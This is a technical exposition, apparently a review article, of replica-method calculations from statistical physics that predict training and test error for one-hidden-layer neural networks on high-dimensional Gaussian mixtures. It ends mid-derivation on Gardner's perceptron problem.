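# Replica calculations of training and test error for one-hidden-layer networks on high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures

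## The learning problem and the limit in which it can be solved

The replica method is a technique from statistical physics for averaging the logarithm of a random quantity. Physicists developed it for spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. In learning theory, researchers use it to predict a neural network's error after training, without training one. For a network with one hidden layer and data from a Gaussian mixture, the method replaces a minimisation over a very large number of weights with a small set of equations, whose solution gives the network's error on its training data and on new data.

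### The data, the network and its errors

A Gaussian mixture in $d$ dimensions has $K$ clusters. To draw a point, one picks cluster $k$ with probability $\rho_k$ and then draws $x$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, so that the density is

$$P(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,\mathcal N(x\,|\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

In a classification task the label $y$ is usually the cluster, or a class made up of several clusters. Because the clusters overlap, some errors are unavoidable. For two equally likely clusters with means $\pm\mu$ and identity covariance, the best possible rule is the sign of $\mu^\top x$. It errs with probability $Q(\|\mu\|)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. For $\|\mu\|=1$ that is about 16 per cent.

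A network with one hidden layer and $r$ hidden units computes

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{r}a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_j^\top x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The vectors $w_j$ are the columns of a $d\times r$ weight matrix $w$, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and the output weights $a_j$ stay fixed in the simplest versions. The $r$ numbers $w^\top x/\sqrt d$ are the inputs to the hidden units, called the local field of the point $x$. The factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps the local field of order one when the weights are of order one. A linear classifier is the case $r=1$ with $\sigma(h)=h$.

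Training means empirical risk minimisation. Given $n$ labelled points, one looks for the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$\mathcal R(w)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(y^\nu,\frac{w^\top x^\nu}{\sqrt d}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ contains the activation and the output weights, and grows as the network's output moves away from the label. For labels $\pm1$ and output $z$, common choices are the square loss $(y-z)^2/2$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$. The second term, the ridge penalty, discourages large weights.

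The training loss $\epsilon_\ell$ is the average of $\ell$ over the training points at $w=\hat w$. The training error $\epsilon_t$ is the fraction of those points that the network misclassifies, and the test error $\epsilon_g$ is the probability that it misclassifies a new point from the same mixture. With the logistic loss, $\epsilon_\ell$ is positive even when $\epsilon_t$ is zero. These definitions follow *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, 2021). The main review of the subject, *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024), instead uses "training loss" for the whole minimised risk $\mathcal R(\hat w)$, so formulas from the two works differ by the penalty term and a factor of $n$.

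### Exact curves and worst-case bounds

Statistical learning theory has traditionally bounded the gap between test and training error. One bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. With high probability, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n}$ for any data distribution. A tighter bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in the class can match labels assigned by coin flips. If the complexity is 1, the class can fit these labels perfectly and the bound is uninformative.

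A sharp, or exact, asymptotic result is an equality that gives the limiting value of the test error, including constants, at each ratio of sample size to dimension, for one specified data distribution and training procedure.

Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, compared the two kinds of result on the committee machine, a one-hidden-layer network that outputs the majority sign of its $\pm 1$ hidden units. Their inputs were Gaussian, and the labels came from a "teacher", a second committee machine with weights unknown to the learner. With $\alpha=n/d$, they expect the Rademacher complexity to stay at 1 until $\alpha$ is of order $r\sqrt{\log r}$, and then to fall like $\sqrt{r\sqrt{\log r}/\alpha}$. The true error of a learner that picks its weights at random from those consistent with the data falls like $r/\alpha$. Quadrupling the data therefore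 halves the bound but quarters the error. The bound is still correct, but it has to hold for every labelling rule, including random labels.

Exact curves also have features that a smooth bound cannot show. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, in *The committee machine* (2018), studied the best possible learner for a teacher with two hidden units and Gaussian weights. Below $\alpha\simeq2.04$, both the learner's hidden units learn the same function. Above it, each aligns with a different teacher unit, and the error drops quickly.

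Constants also matter when choosing a training method. With unlimited data per dimension, a broad family of convex losses leads to the same optimal classifier, so a theory of that regime cannot rank them. At finite $n/d$ their errors differ. In *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, Mai and Liao (2019) derived the error for two clusters with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance, and proved that the square loss with a well-tuned ridge penalty gives the lowest test error of the smooth convex losses they considered. This is a little surprising, since the logistic loss corresponds to maximum likelihood. However, the result is specific to this mixture. Other researchers had found the square loss suboptimal for unstructured Gaussian inputs with labels from a generalised linear model, so an exact theory has to be redone when the data model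 changes.

### The proportional limit and why the errors settle

The exact results hold in the proportional limit, where the number of points $n$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity with the sample complexity $\alpha=n/d$ fixed, while $r$, $K$ and the lengths of the cluster means stay finite. If $n$ grew at fixed $d$, overfitting would disappear and the trained network would approach the best classifier in its class. If $n$ grew much more slowly than $d$, noise would obscure the cluster means and the network would learn almost nothing. At fixed $\alpha$, the amount of data per weight stays finite, so the network can learn from the data but can also overfit it.

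Two training sets of the same size give different weights $\hat w$. Why should they give the same error? The linear classifier on two clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ shows the reason. The local field of a new point with label $+1$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$m=\frac{\hat w^\top\mu}{\sqrt d},\qquad q=\frac{\hat w^\top\hat w}{d}.$$

The classifier errs when this field is negative, which happens with probability

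$$\epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt q}\right).$$

The other cluster gives the same value by symmetry. So the $d$ weights affect the test error only through two averages over coordinates, the mean $q$ of $\hat w_i^2$ and the mean $m$ of $\hat w_i\,(\sqrt d\,\mu_i)$. If the coordinates of $\hat w$ were independent, both averages would be close to their expectations by the law of large numbers, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt d$.

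The coordinates are not independent, because the same $n$ points determine all of them, but the conclusion still holds because each point has little effect. If one training point changes, the gradient of the risk changes through a vector proportional to $x/\sqrt d$, whose length is of order one. For a convex loss, the ridge penalty keeps the resulting shift of $\hat w$ to a length of order one as well, while $\hat w$ itself has length of order $\sqrt d$. The shift is also nearly orthogonal to both $\mu$ and $\hat w$, so $m$ and $q$ change by only about $1/d$. Since the training points are independent, the Efron-Stein inequality then limits the variance of $m$ or $q$ to roughly $n\times(1/d)^2=\alpha/d$, which vanishes in the limit. The training loss and training error are averages over the $n$ points, and their fluctuations vanish for the same reason.

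With a hidden layer, the two numbers become two sets of summary statistics, which physicists call order parameters: the mean local field in each cluster, $m_k=w^\top\mu_k/\sqrt d$, and its covariance, $q_k=w^\top\Sigma_k w/d$. For two hidden units and four clusters, the means have 8 entries and the covariances have 12, so there are 20 numbers for any $d$. The argument is weaker here because training the hidden layer makes the risk non-convex. If several minima have nearly the same risk, a small change in the data could move the minimiser to one with different summary statistics.

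Loureiro and colleagues proved this convergence for convex losses and any finite number of clusters with general means and covariances. The proof assumes regularity conditions, including that the limiting equations have a unique solution. Their labels are the cluster indices. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) extends the result to labels that follow a different rule.

### The Gibbs measure, the partition function and the free energy

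That the errors converge does not yet say to what. The difficulty is that $\hat w$ is defined only implicitly, as the solution of a minimisation, and one cannot average an unknown solution over random data. Statistical physics gets around this by replacing the single minimiser with a probability distribution over all weights, the Gibbs measure:

$$P_\beta(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta\mathcal R(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int dw\,e^{-\beta\mathcal R(w)} .$$

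The risk plays the role of an energy, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and the normalising constant $Z$ is the partition function. If the risk of one weight matrix exceeds that of another by $\delta$, its density is $e^{-\beta\delta}$ times the other's. The measure is broad at small $\beta$ and contracts around the minimum of the risk as $\beta$ grows.

One can check this contraction directly. Near a unique minimum the risk is approximately $\mathcal R(\hat w)$ plus a quadratic form with a matrix $H$ of second derivatives. The Gibbs measure is then close to a Gaussian centred on $\hat w$ with covariance $H^{-1}/\beta$, and this covariance shrinks to zero. Doing the Gaussian integral for $Z$ gives

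$$-\frac1\beta\ln Z\;\approx\;\mathcal R(\hat w)+\frac{rd}{2\beta}\ln\frac{\beta}{2\pi}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\det H .$$

As $\beta\to\infty$, only the minimal risk remains. (For a linear classifier with the square loss, the formula is exact at every $\beta$.) The average of any quantity over $P_\beta$ also tends to its value at $\hat w$, so an ordinary integral replaces the minimisation.

The free energy is the averaged logarithm of $Z$ with a change of sign, per unit of $\beta$ and per dimension:

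$$f=-\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta d}\,\mathbb E\ln Z .$$

The expectation is over training sets. At zero temperature ($\beta\to\infty$), $f$ equals the minimal risk per dimension, which is $\alpha\,\epsilon_\ell$ plus $\lambda/2$ times the limit of $\|\hat w\|^2/d$. This second term, the penalty, equals $\lambda\,\partial f/\partial\lambda$, so the training loss is $\epsilon_\ell=(f-\lambda\,\partial f/\partial\lambda)/\alpha$.

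The calculation must average the logarithm of $Z$, because averaging $Z$ itself, though far easier, gives the wrong answer. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why with products of random factors. Take 100 independent factors, each equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability. A typical product contains about fifty twos and is near $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$. The mean of the product is $1.5^{100}\approx4\times10^{17}$, about 360 times larger, because rare draws with about 67 twos dominate it. The logarithm of the product is a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers its average describes a typical product. The partition function is also built from many random factors, one for each training point, so its average logarithm, unlike its mean, describes the typical training set. The replica method obtains this average logarithm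 from averages of powers $Z^s$ as $s$ goes to zero.

A free energy can yield summary statistics as well as the minimal risk. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, shows how in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, which has no random data. It consists of $d$ variables $s_i=\pm1$, and its energy, $-d\,(m^2/2+hm)$, depends only on their average $m$ and an external field $h$. The number of configurations with average $m$ grows like $e^{dS(m)}$, where $S$ is the binary entropy. The partition function is thus a sum of terms

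$$\exp\!\left\{d\left[\tfrac{\beta}{2}m^2+\beta hm+S(m)\right]\right\},$$

and for large $d$ the largest term dominates. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $m=\tanh(\beta(m+h))$, one equation in one unknown in place of a sum over $2^d$ configurations. At $\beta=1.5$ and $h=0$ the dominant values are $m\approx\pm0.86$, and any other average is exponentially unlikely. The calculation for a network ends in the same way, with more unknowns.

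### From Gardner's perceptron to Gaussian mixtures

Elizabeth Gardner brought this approach to learning in 1987 and 1988. Physicists had usually fixed a neural network's connections and let the states of its neurons fluctuate. Gardner instead let the connections vary, held a set of random patterns fixed, and computed the fraction of all possible weight vectors that classify every pattern correctly. For a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, with $N$ real weights of fixed total length, solutions exist only up to $2N$ patterns. Gardner and Bernard Derrida then treated the number of patterns that fail a required margin as an energy and gave it a temperature, which yields the Gibbs measure above with a loss that counts these failures. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived these results without replicas as a tribute to Gardner after her death. He added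 one pattern, then one weight, to a large system and required the statistics to stay consistent.

Test error is not meaningful when labels are random, because there is no rule to learn, so physicists turned to labels generated by a teacher network. They also extended the calculations to the committee machine. For decades these results relied on the replica method and related heuristics. In 2018, Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for the committee machine in the case where the learner knows the distribution of the teacher's weights.

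Most of this work used inputs without cluster structure. *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (2024) cites 2017 and 2018 studies of support vector machines on two-cluster mixtures. The mixture became a standard model from 2019 on, and replicas were one of several tools used to study it. Mai and Liao based their analysis on leaving out one data point or one feature at a time. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020) gives a rigorous analysis of ridge, hinge and logistic classifiers when the clusters overlap so much that even someone who knew their centres would misclassify a finite fraction of points. Loureiro and colleagues then unified the earlier formulas for two or more clusters in one theorem, which they proved by tracking an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing.

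Work on the mixture problem began to include hidden layers at about the same time. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) reports that a network with only a few hidden units outperforms kernel methods, which use fixed features, on an XOR-like mixture. Its analysis follows training step by step, using each data point once, so it does not describe the minimiser of an empirical risk. Cui's review describes this minimiser using a single replica calculation for a general model with finitely many hidden units and Gaussian-mixture inputs. The model's special cases include linear classifiers and denoising autoencoders.

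Two papers from 2025 go further. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* treats networks whose hidden layer has taken one training step on structured mixtures. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* applies the replica method to networks whose width grows in proportion to the dimension, with Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a teacher. In this second setting, the number of summary statistics no longer stays finite, and the calculation must also assume that the outputs of the different replicas are jointly Gaussian. This assumption is unproven, but the predicted error curves match simulations closely.

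## Choosing the mixture, the network and the scaling

The replica calculation works only if a few numbers capture everything the data and weights contribute to the error. Whether they do depends on the distance between clusters, the size of the weights, the width of the hidden layer and how the covariances relate to one another.

### The scale of the means and the weights

As above, the cluster means have finite norm, the weights have entries of order one, and the local field includes a factor $1/\sqrt d$.

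The scale of the means determines how hard the problem is. For two equally likely clusters $\mathcal N(\pm\mu,I)$ with $\|\mu\|=1$ and $d=1000$, a typical entry of $\mu$ is about 0.03, against noise of standard deviation 1, so no single coordinate carries much information about the cluster. Distances between points don't carry much either. The squared distance between two points from the same cluster has mean 2000 and standard deviation about 89, and moving one of them to the other cluster adds only 4 to the mean. A classifier therefore has to learn from the training data how to combine all the coordinates.

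The simplest way to find one is to multiply each training point by its label $\pm1$ and take the average. The result is $\mu$ plus noise of squared length about $d/n=1/\alpha$, so a linear classifier with these weights has test error

$$\epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+1/\alpha}}\right).$$

For $\|\mu\|=1$, this error is 24 per cent at $\alpha=1$ and 19 per cent at $\alpha=4$, and it approaches the best possible 16 per cent as $\alpha$ grows. The two terms under the root are comparable, so the amount of data noticeably affects the error.

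This balance disappears at other separations. With $\|\mu\|=0.1$, even a classifier that uses the true $\mu$ errs 46 per cent of the time, and if the norm shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, no classifier does better than chance in the limit. With $\|\mu\|=10$, the averaging rule already has an error of order $10^{-23}$ at $\alpha=1$, so there is no meaningful learning curve to predict. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) describes the same two extremes for mixtures with more clusters. When the means are close relative to the noise, the best possible error is close to random guessing. When they are far apart, assigning each point to the nearest mean is effectively optimal, and the error is exponentially small.

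At still larger separations, the clusters can be identified from pairwise distances alone. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) considers two Gaussians whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta$ may grow with $d$. Points from different clusters are typically $\sqrt{\Delta^2+2d}$ apart, and points from the same cluster $\sqrt{2d}$. For the difference to exceed a constant, $\Delta$ must be at least of order $d^{1/4}$. One set of experiments used $\Delta=2\sqrt d$ and 100 points from each Gaussian. Picking one point at random and grouping it with its nearest neighbours sorted every point correctly in all the dimensions tried, without any training.

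The covariances need a similar condition. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) keeps the norm of the mean of order one, along with the norms of the covariance matrix and its inverse, so the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction. Loureiro and colleagues assume positive definite covariances with bounded norms and allow random means as long as the expected size of their inner products stays finite.

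Each column $w_j$ has entries of order one and so a length of order $\sqrt d$, which means the mean local field $w_j^\top\mu_k/\sqrt d$ is at most of order one. Random weights give a mean local field of only order $1/\sqrt d$, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to $\mu_k$. A mean local field of order one therefore indicates that training has aligned the hidden unit with the cluster means.

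This scaling also balances the two parts of the risk at fixed $\lambda$, since the sum of $n$ losses is of order $\alpha d$ and the ridge penalty is of order $d$. Most software omits the factor $1/\sqrt d$, which changes the ridge strength needed to match a simulation to the theory. In terms of $u=w/\sqrt d$, the hidden units receive $u^\top x$ and the penalty is $(\lambda d/2)\|u\|^2$. The matching ridge strength is therefore $\lambda d$ if the code sums the losses, or $\lambda/\alpha$ if it averages them.

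### Why a few numbers determine the test error

One can write a new point from cluster $k$ as $x=\mu_k+\Sigma_k^{1/2}z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. Its local field is

$$h=\frac{w^\top x}{\sqrt d}=m_k+\frac{w^\top\Sigma_k^{1/2}z}{\sqrt d}.$$

The first term is the mean local field defined earlier. If the weights do not depend on this point, the second is a linear function of $z$ and therefore Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance $q_k=w^\top\Sigma_k w/d$. Given the cluster, then,

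$$h\sim\mathcal N(m_k,q_k).$$

This is exact for every $d$ and does not rely on a central limit theorem. It holds for any weights independent of the test point, including random initial weights and weights partway through training.

The rest of the network acts only on $h$. If cluster $k$ has label $y_k=\pm1$ and the network classifies by the sign of its output, the test error is

$$\epsilon_g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\,\Pr_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_r)}\!\left[\,y_k\sum_{j=1}^{r}a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\big(m_k+q_k^{1/2}\xi\big)_j\right)<0\right].$$

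An average over $d$ dimensions has become $K$ integrals over $r$ variables. For one linear unit and two opposite clusters, the result reduces to the earlier formula $Q(m/\sqrt q)$. The replica calculation gives the values still needed, which are the $m_k$ and $q_k$ that training produces.

Unlike the local fields of test points, those of training points are generally not Gaussian, because the weights depend on the training points and minimising the risk moves their fields towards values with a lower loss. In the theorem of Loureiro and colleagues, a training point's field is a non-linear function of a Gaussian vector with the same mean $m_k$ and covariance $q_k$. This function depends on the loss and on a further matrix $V_k$, so calculating the training error requires more information than calculating the test error.

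The number of summary statistics follows from the shapes of $m_k$ and $q_k$. Each mean has $r$ entries and each symmetric covariance has $r(r+1)/2$, which gives

$$K\left[r+\frac{r(r+1)}{2}\right]=\frac{K\,r\,(r+3)}{2}$$

numbers in total. Ten clusters and five hidden units need 200, whether the network has five thousand weights or five million. Symmetry often reduces the count. The 20 numbers for four clusters and two units fall to 11 if all clusters share one covariance, since the $q_k$ are then equal. If the four means also form two opposite pairs, $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, then 7 numbers remain.

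The saddle-point equations also involve the matrices $V_k$, which have the same shape as $q_k$, and a conjugate variable for each of the three quantities. This makes $2Kr(r+2)$ unknowns in total, or 64 for four clusters and two units without symmetry. A computer can easily handle 64 coupled equations, but the count is independent of $d$ only if $K$ and $r$ stay finite.

### Covariances with common eigenvectors

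Each mean $\mu_k$ has $d$ entries and each covariance $\Sigma_k$ has $d^2$, so a limiting theory needs a description of them that does not depend on $d$. The usual condition is that all the $\Sigma_k$ have the same eigenvectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$, although their eigenvalues may differ. Let $\gamma_i^k$ be the eigenvalue of $\Sigma_k$ along $e_i$, and let $\tau_i^k=\sqrt d\,e_i^\top\mu_k$ be the projection of the mean, rescaled by $\sqrt d$ so that it is typically of order one.

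Each direction $i$ now has a list of $2K$ numbers, an eigenvalue and a projected mean for every cluster. As $d$ grows, the distribution of these lists over the $d$ directions must approach a fixed limit $\nu$:

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\delta(\gamma_k-\gamma_i^k)\,\delta(\tau_k-\tau_i^k)\;\longrightarrow\;\nu(\gamma,\tau).$$

The left-hand side is a histogram that gives each direction weight $1/d$. The average of $\tau_k^2$ must converge as well, because it equals $\|\mu_k\|^2$.

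For identity covariances and independent Gaussian means, every $\gamma_k$ under $\nu$ equals 1 and the $\tau_k$ are independent Gaussians. In general, the eigenvalues and projections must be described jointly. Suppose two clusters with means $\pm\mu$ share a covariance with variance 1 in half the directions and 4 in the other half, and $\|\mu\|=1$. The best possible error, $Q\big(\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\big)$, is 16 per cent if $\mu$ lies in the low-variance directions and 31 per cent if it lies in the high-variance directions, although the eigenvalues and the length of the mean are the same in both cases.

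The summary statistics also become averages over directions. With $\tilde w_i=w^\top e_i$, the $r$ weights along direction $i$,

$$m_k=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tau_i^k\,\tilde w_i,\qquad q_k=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\gamma_i^k\,\tilde w_i\tilde w_i^\top .$$

A common eigenbasis helps most later, when the calculation integrates out the weights, which involves the inverse of an $rd\times rd$ matrix. With a ridge penalty as well, this matrix splits into $d$ blocks of size $r\times r$, and the sum over blocks becomes an integral over $\nu$. For two hidden units and $d=1000$, one inverts $2\times2$ matrices instead of a $2000\times2000$ matrix.

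Common eigenvectors are therefore convenient but not required. The main theorem of Loureiro and colleagues allows covariances with different eigenvectors, and the integral over $\nu$ follows as a corollary. Without common eigenvectors, the number of summary statistics stays the same, but one generally has to evaluate the equations with large matrices at a finite $d$.

### The sequence multi-index model

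The argument about local fields applies whenever the loss depends on the data only through a few projections, whatever the other details of the activation or the loss. Cui turns this observation into a general template, the sequence multi-index model. A multi-index function is a function of a few linear projections of its input, and "sequence" means that the input consists of several vectors.

In this model each data point $x$ is an $L\times d$ matrix whose $L$ rows are called tokens, as in language models. Token $\ell$ comes from its own Gaussian mixture with $K_\ell$ clusters, and $c=(c_1,\dots,c_L)$ records the cluster of each token. These cluster choices may depend on one another, much as the grammatical type of one word affects the type of the next. Training minimises

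$$\mathcal R(w)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{n}\ell\!\left(\frac{x^\nu w_\star}{\sqrt d},\;\frac{x^\nu w}{\sqrt d},\;\frac{w^\top w}{d},\;c^\nu\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $w_\star$ is a $d\times t$ matrix of target weights, used when a teacher network generates the labels. The test error averages a second function of the same four arguments over new data. The number of tokens $L$ and the number of target directions $t$ stay finite, like $r$.

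A classifier with one hidden layer and fixed output weights uses only part of this template. The table gives the correspondence for a mixture of $K$ clusters with labels $y_k=\pm1$.

| Template | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens $L$ | 1 |
| Mixture for the token | The $K$ clusters, with $\rho_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ |
| Trained weights $w$ | The hidden layer; column $w_j$ belongs to unit $j$ |
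| First argument, $xw_\star/\sqrt d$ | Absent, because the cluster determines the label |
| Second argument, $xw/\sqrt d$ | The local field $h$ |
| Third argument, $w^\top w/d$ | Not used |
| Fourth argument, $c$ | The cluster, which gives the label $y_c$ |
| Loss, for squared error | $\tfrac12\big(y_c-\sum_j a_j\sigma(h_j)\big)^2$ |
| Test function | 1 if $y_c\sum_j a_j\sigma(h_j)<0$, and 0 otherwise |

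The activation, the output weights and the labelling rule all enter the derivation through the loss. Replacing a ReLU, $\sigma(h)=\max(0,h)$, with a hyperbolic tangent therefore changes only one function of $r$ variables.

Fixing the output weights $a$ is also a mild restriction. There are only $r$ of them, so one can compute the minimal risk for each $a$ and then minimise over $a$. Loureiro and colleagues handle the biases of their linear classifier in a similar way, by adding one condition that determines them. With ReLU units, however, trained output weights need their own penalty. Without it, halving $w$ and doubling $a$ would leave the output unchanged but reduce $\|w\|^2$, so repeated rescaling could make the ridge penalty arbitrarily small.

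If a teacher generates the labels, the loss depends on its first argument, and each cluster requires an additional $r\times t$ matrix, $\theta_k=w^\top\Sigma_kw_\star/d$, which measures how closely the trained units align with the teacher's. The template also covers random-features models, a single layer of dot-product attention, and denoising autoencoders, where the clean point and the noise are treated as two tokens. Cui adds a case that had not been fully analyzed before, in which a pair of networks with shared weights learns whether two points come from the same cluster. The number of clusters can also be infinite, and a continuum of clusters with different variances produces heavy-tailed data.

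### Networks whose width grows with the dimension

The template excludes networks in which $r$ grows in proportion to $d$. In such a network, the number of weights and the number of entries in $q_k$ are both of order $d^2$, so replacing the weights by their overlaps no longer simplifies the problem.

The calculation also breaks down when $r$ is proportional to $d$. For finite $r$, it ends in an integral of $e^{d\Phi}$ over a finite number of overlaps, where $\Phi$ depends on the overlaps and does not grow with $d$. The maximum of $\Phi$ then dominates the integral, as in the Curie–Weiss model. When $r$ is proportional to $d$ and the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the exponent and the number of integration variables are both of order $d^2$. The combined fluctuations of these variables then contribute at the same order as the exponent, so one cannot evaluate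 the integral by maximising the exponent over each overlap.

A network with $r=\kappa d$ hidden units has $\kappa d^2$ hidden-layer weights, so the number of data points $n$ must also be of order $d^2$ to match it. With $n\propto d$, the network has far more weights than data. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), recent work shows that fully connected networks in this regime reduce to optimally regularised kernel methods, with only limited feature learning. For a network of finite width, by contrast, the number of data points per weight diverges when $n\propto d^2$, and overfitting disappears.

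Barbier and colleagues study the harder regime, with $r/d$ and $n/d^2$ fixed, for one or more hidden layers. They combine the replica method with a tool from random matrix theory, the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral. For real symmetric $N\times N$ matrices $A$ and $B$, it is the average

$$\int dO\,\exp\!\left\{\frac N2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[OAO^\top B\right]\right\}$$

over all rotations $O$. The integral is simple if one of the matrices has a small rank compared with $N$, and networks of finite width involve only such low-rank matrices. If the width is proportional to $d$, both matrices can have a rank of order $N$. A formula for the limit exists, but researchers can evaluate it in only a few cases.

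The wide network also learns differently. Expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, splits the teacher's output into a linear part with $d$ coefficients, a quadratic part with about $d^2/2$, a cubic part with order $d^3$, and so on. With order $d^2$ samples, the student can learn the linear and quadratic parts directly. The higher-order parts act like noise unless the student begins to recover the teacher's individual weights.

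For one hidden layer, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* predicts two phases. At small $n/d^2$, the student learns only non-linear combinations of the teacher's weights, and the error does not depend on whether those weights are Gaussian or $\pm1$. For only some activations and weight distributions, there is a threshold in $n/d^2$ above which the student's units align with the teacher's and the error falls faster. Practical algorithms may fail to find this aligned solution, or may need time exponential in $d$ to find it.

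These results describe a Bayes-optimal student, which is given the teacher's architecture and weight distribution. They do not describe the minimiser of a regularised loss on a Gaussian mixture. When Cui wrote the review in 2024, an exact analysis of empirical risk minimisation was not yet possible for fully trained networks of this width. Exact results covered procedures that are easier to analyse, such as Bayesian learning, training only the output weights, or taking a single gradient step.

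The width $r$ can also be large but much smaller than $d$. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, for empirical risk minimisation with fixed output weights, Gaussian inputs and $n/(rd)$ fixed. They first let $d$ go to infinity at fixed $r$, which gives the usual $r\times r$ overlap matrices, and then make $r$ large. They assume that, because the hidden units are interchangeable, each matrix has one value on its diagonal and another off it. Two numbers then describe each matrix, and six describe the whole problem. The off-diagonal entries must be of order $1/r$, since otherwise the correlations between the $r(r-1)$ pairs of units would make the variance of the output diverge.

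The order of the limits matters. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues regard widths that grow with $d$, such as $r\propto\sqrt d$, as a heuristic extension of their result. They compare their Bayes-optimal error with the error predicted by a theory for widths proportional to $d$. The two agree for activations whose Hermite expansion has no quadratic term. For other activations, they agree at every sample size only when $r/d$ goes to zero. Otherwise, they agree only when data are abundant.

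## Averaging over the training set with replicas

When the width and the number of clusters stay finite, the average of $\ln Z$ over training sets reduces to an optimisation over a limited number of overlaps. In the simplest supervised case, the labels are the cluster identities rather than the outputs of a teacher network, so every point from cluster $k$ has label $y_k$.

### The replica identity

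For a positive random variable $Z$ and a small exponent $s$,

$$Z^s=e^{s\ln Z}=1+s\ln Z+O(s^2).$$

Averaging both sides and rearranging gives the replica identity, which has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\mathbb E Z^s-1}{s}=\lim_{s\to0}\frac1s\ln\mathbb E Z^s .$$

*Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* credits the replica method to Kac, in the 1960s. The method helps because, for a whole number $s$, $Z^s$ is a product of $s$ integrals, which one can average over the data. Averaging the logarithm of an integral is usually intractable.

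The earlier product of 100 random factors, each 1 or 2 with equal probability, shows the identity at work. Its moments are

$$\mathbb E Z^s=\left(\frac{1+2^s}{2}\right)^{100},$$

and its average logarithm is $50\ln2\approx34.66$. The quantity $\frac1s\ln\mathbb E Z^s$ equals 45.8 at $s=2$, 40.5 at $s=1$, 35.3 at $s=0.1$ and 34.7 at $s=0.01$. As $s$ shrinks, the rare large products lose their influence and the typical ones take over.

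The form $(\mathbb E Z^s-1)/s$ converges more slowly than the logarithmic form because it is accurate only when $s\ln Z$ is small. It is still about 330 at $s=0.1$ and 41.5 at $s=0.01$. For a network, $\ln Z$ grows in proportion to $d$, so the logarithmic form is the useful one when $d$ goes to infinity before $s$ goes to zero.

The identity is exact, but the replica method computes $\mathbb E Z^s$ only for $s=1,2,3,\dots$, finds a formula with $s$ as a parameter, and uses that formula near $s=0$. This extension is valid for the 100 factors because the formula holds for every real $s$.

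### Several networks, one training set

For a whole number $s$, the power $Z^s$ is an integral over $s$ weight matrices $w_1,\dots,w_s$. Each one is a replica, a copy of the network with its own weights, and all the replicas share the same $n$ training points. The points are independent, so the average over them is the $n$-th power of an average over one point:

$$\mathbb E Z^s=\int\prod_{a=1}^{s}dw_a\;e^{-\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\sum_a\|w_a\|^2}\left[\mathbb E_{x,y}\,e^{-\beta\sum_a\ell\left(y,\,w_a^\top x/\sqrt d\right)}\right]^{n}.$$

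This is the replicated partition function. It contains no random data, only a fixed function of the $s$ weight matrices.

For a given training set, the replicas are independent draws from the Gibbs measure. Averaging over training sets couples them, which Loureiro describes as a general pattern in replica calculations. The coupling arises because networks with similar weights tend to make errors on the same points.

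Gardner's problem for the perceptron makes this concrete. Suppose the inputs have zero mean and identity covariance, coin flips determine the labels, and $Z$ is the fraction of weight vectors of a fixed length that classify all $n$ points correctly. One weight vector is right about a given point with probability $1/2$. If the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is $c$, both are right with probability

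$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi}.$$

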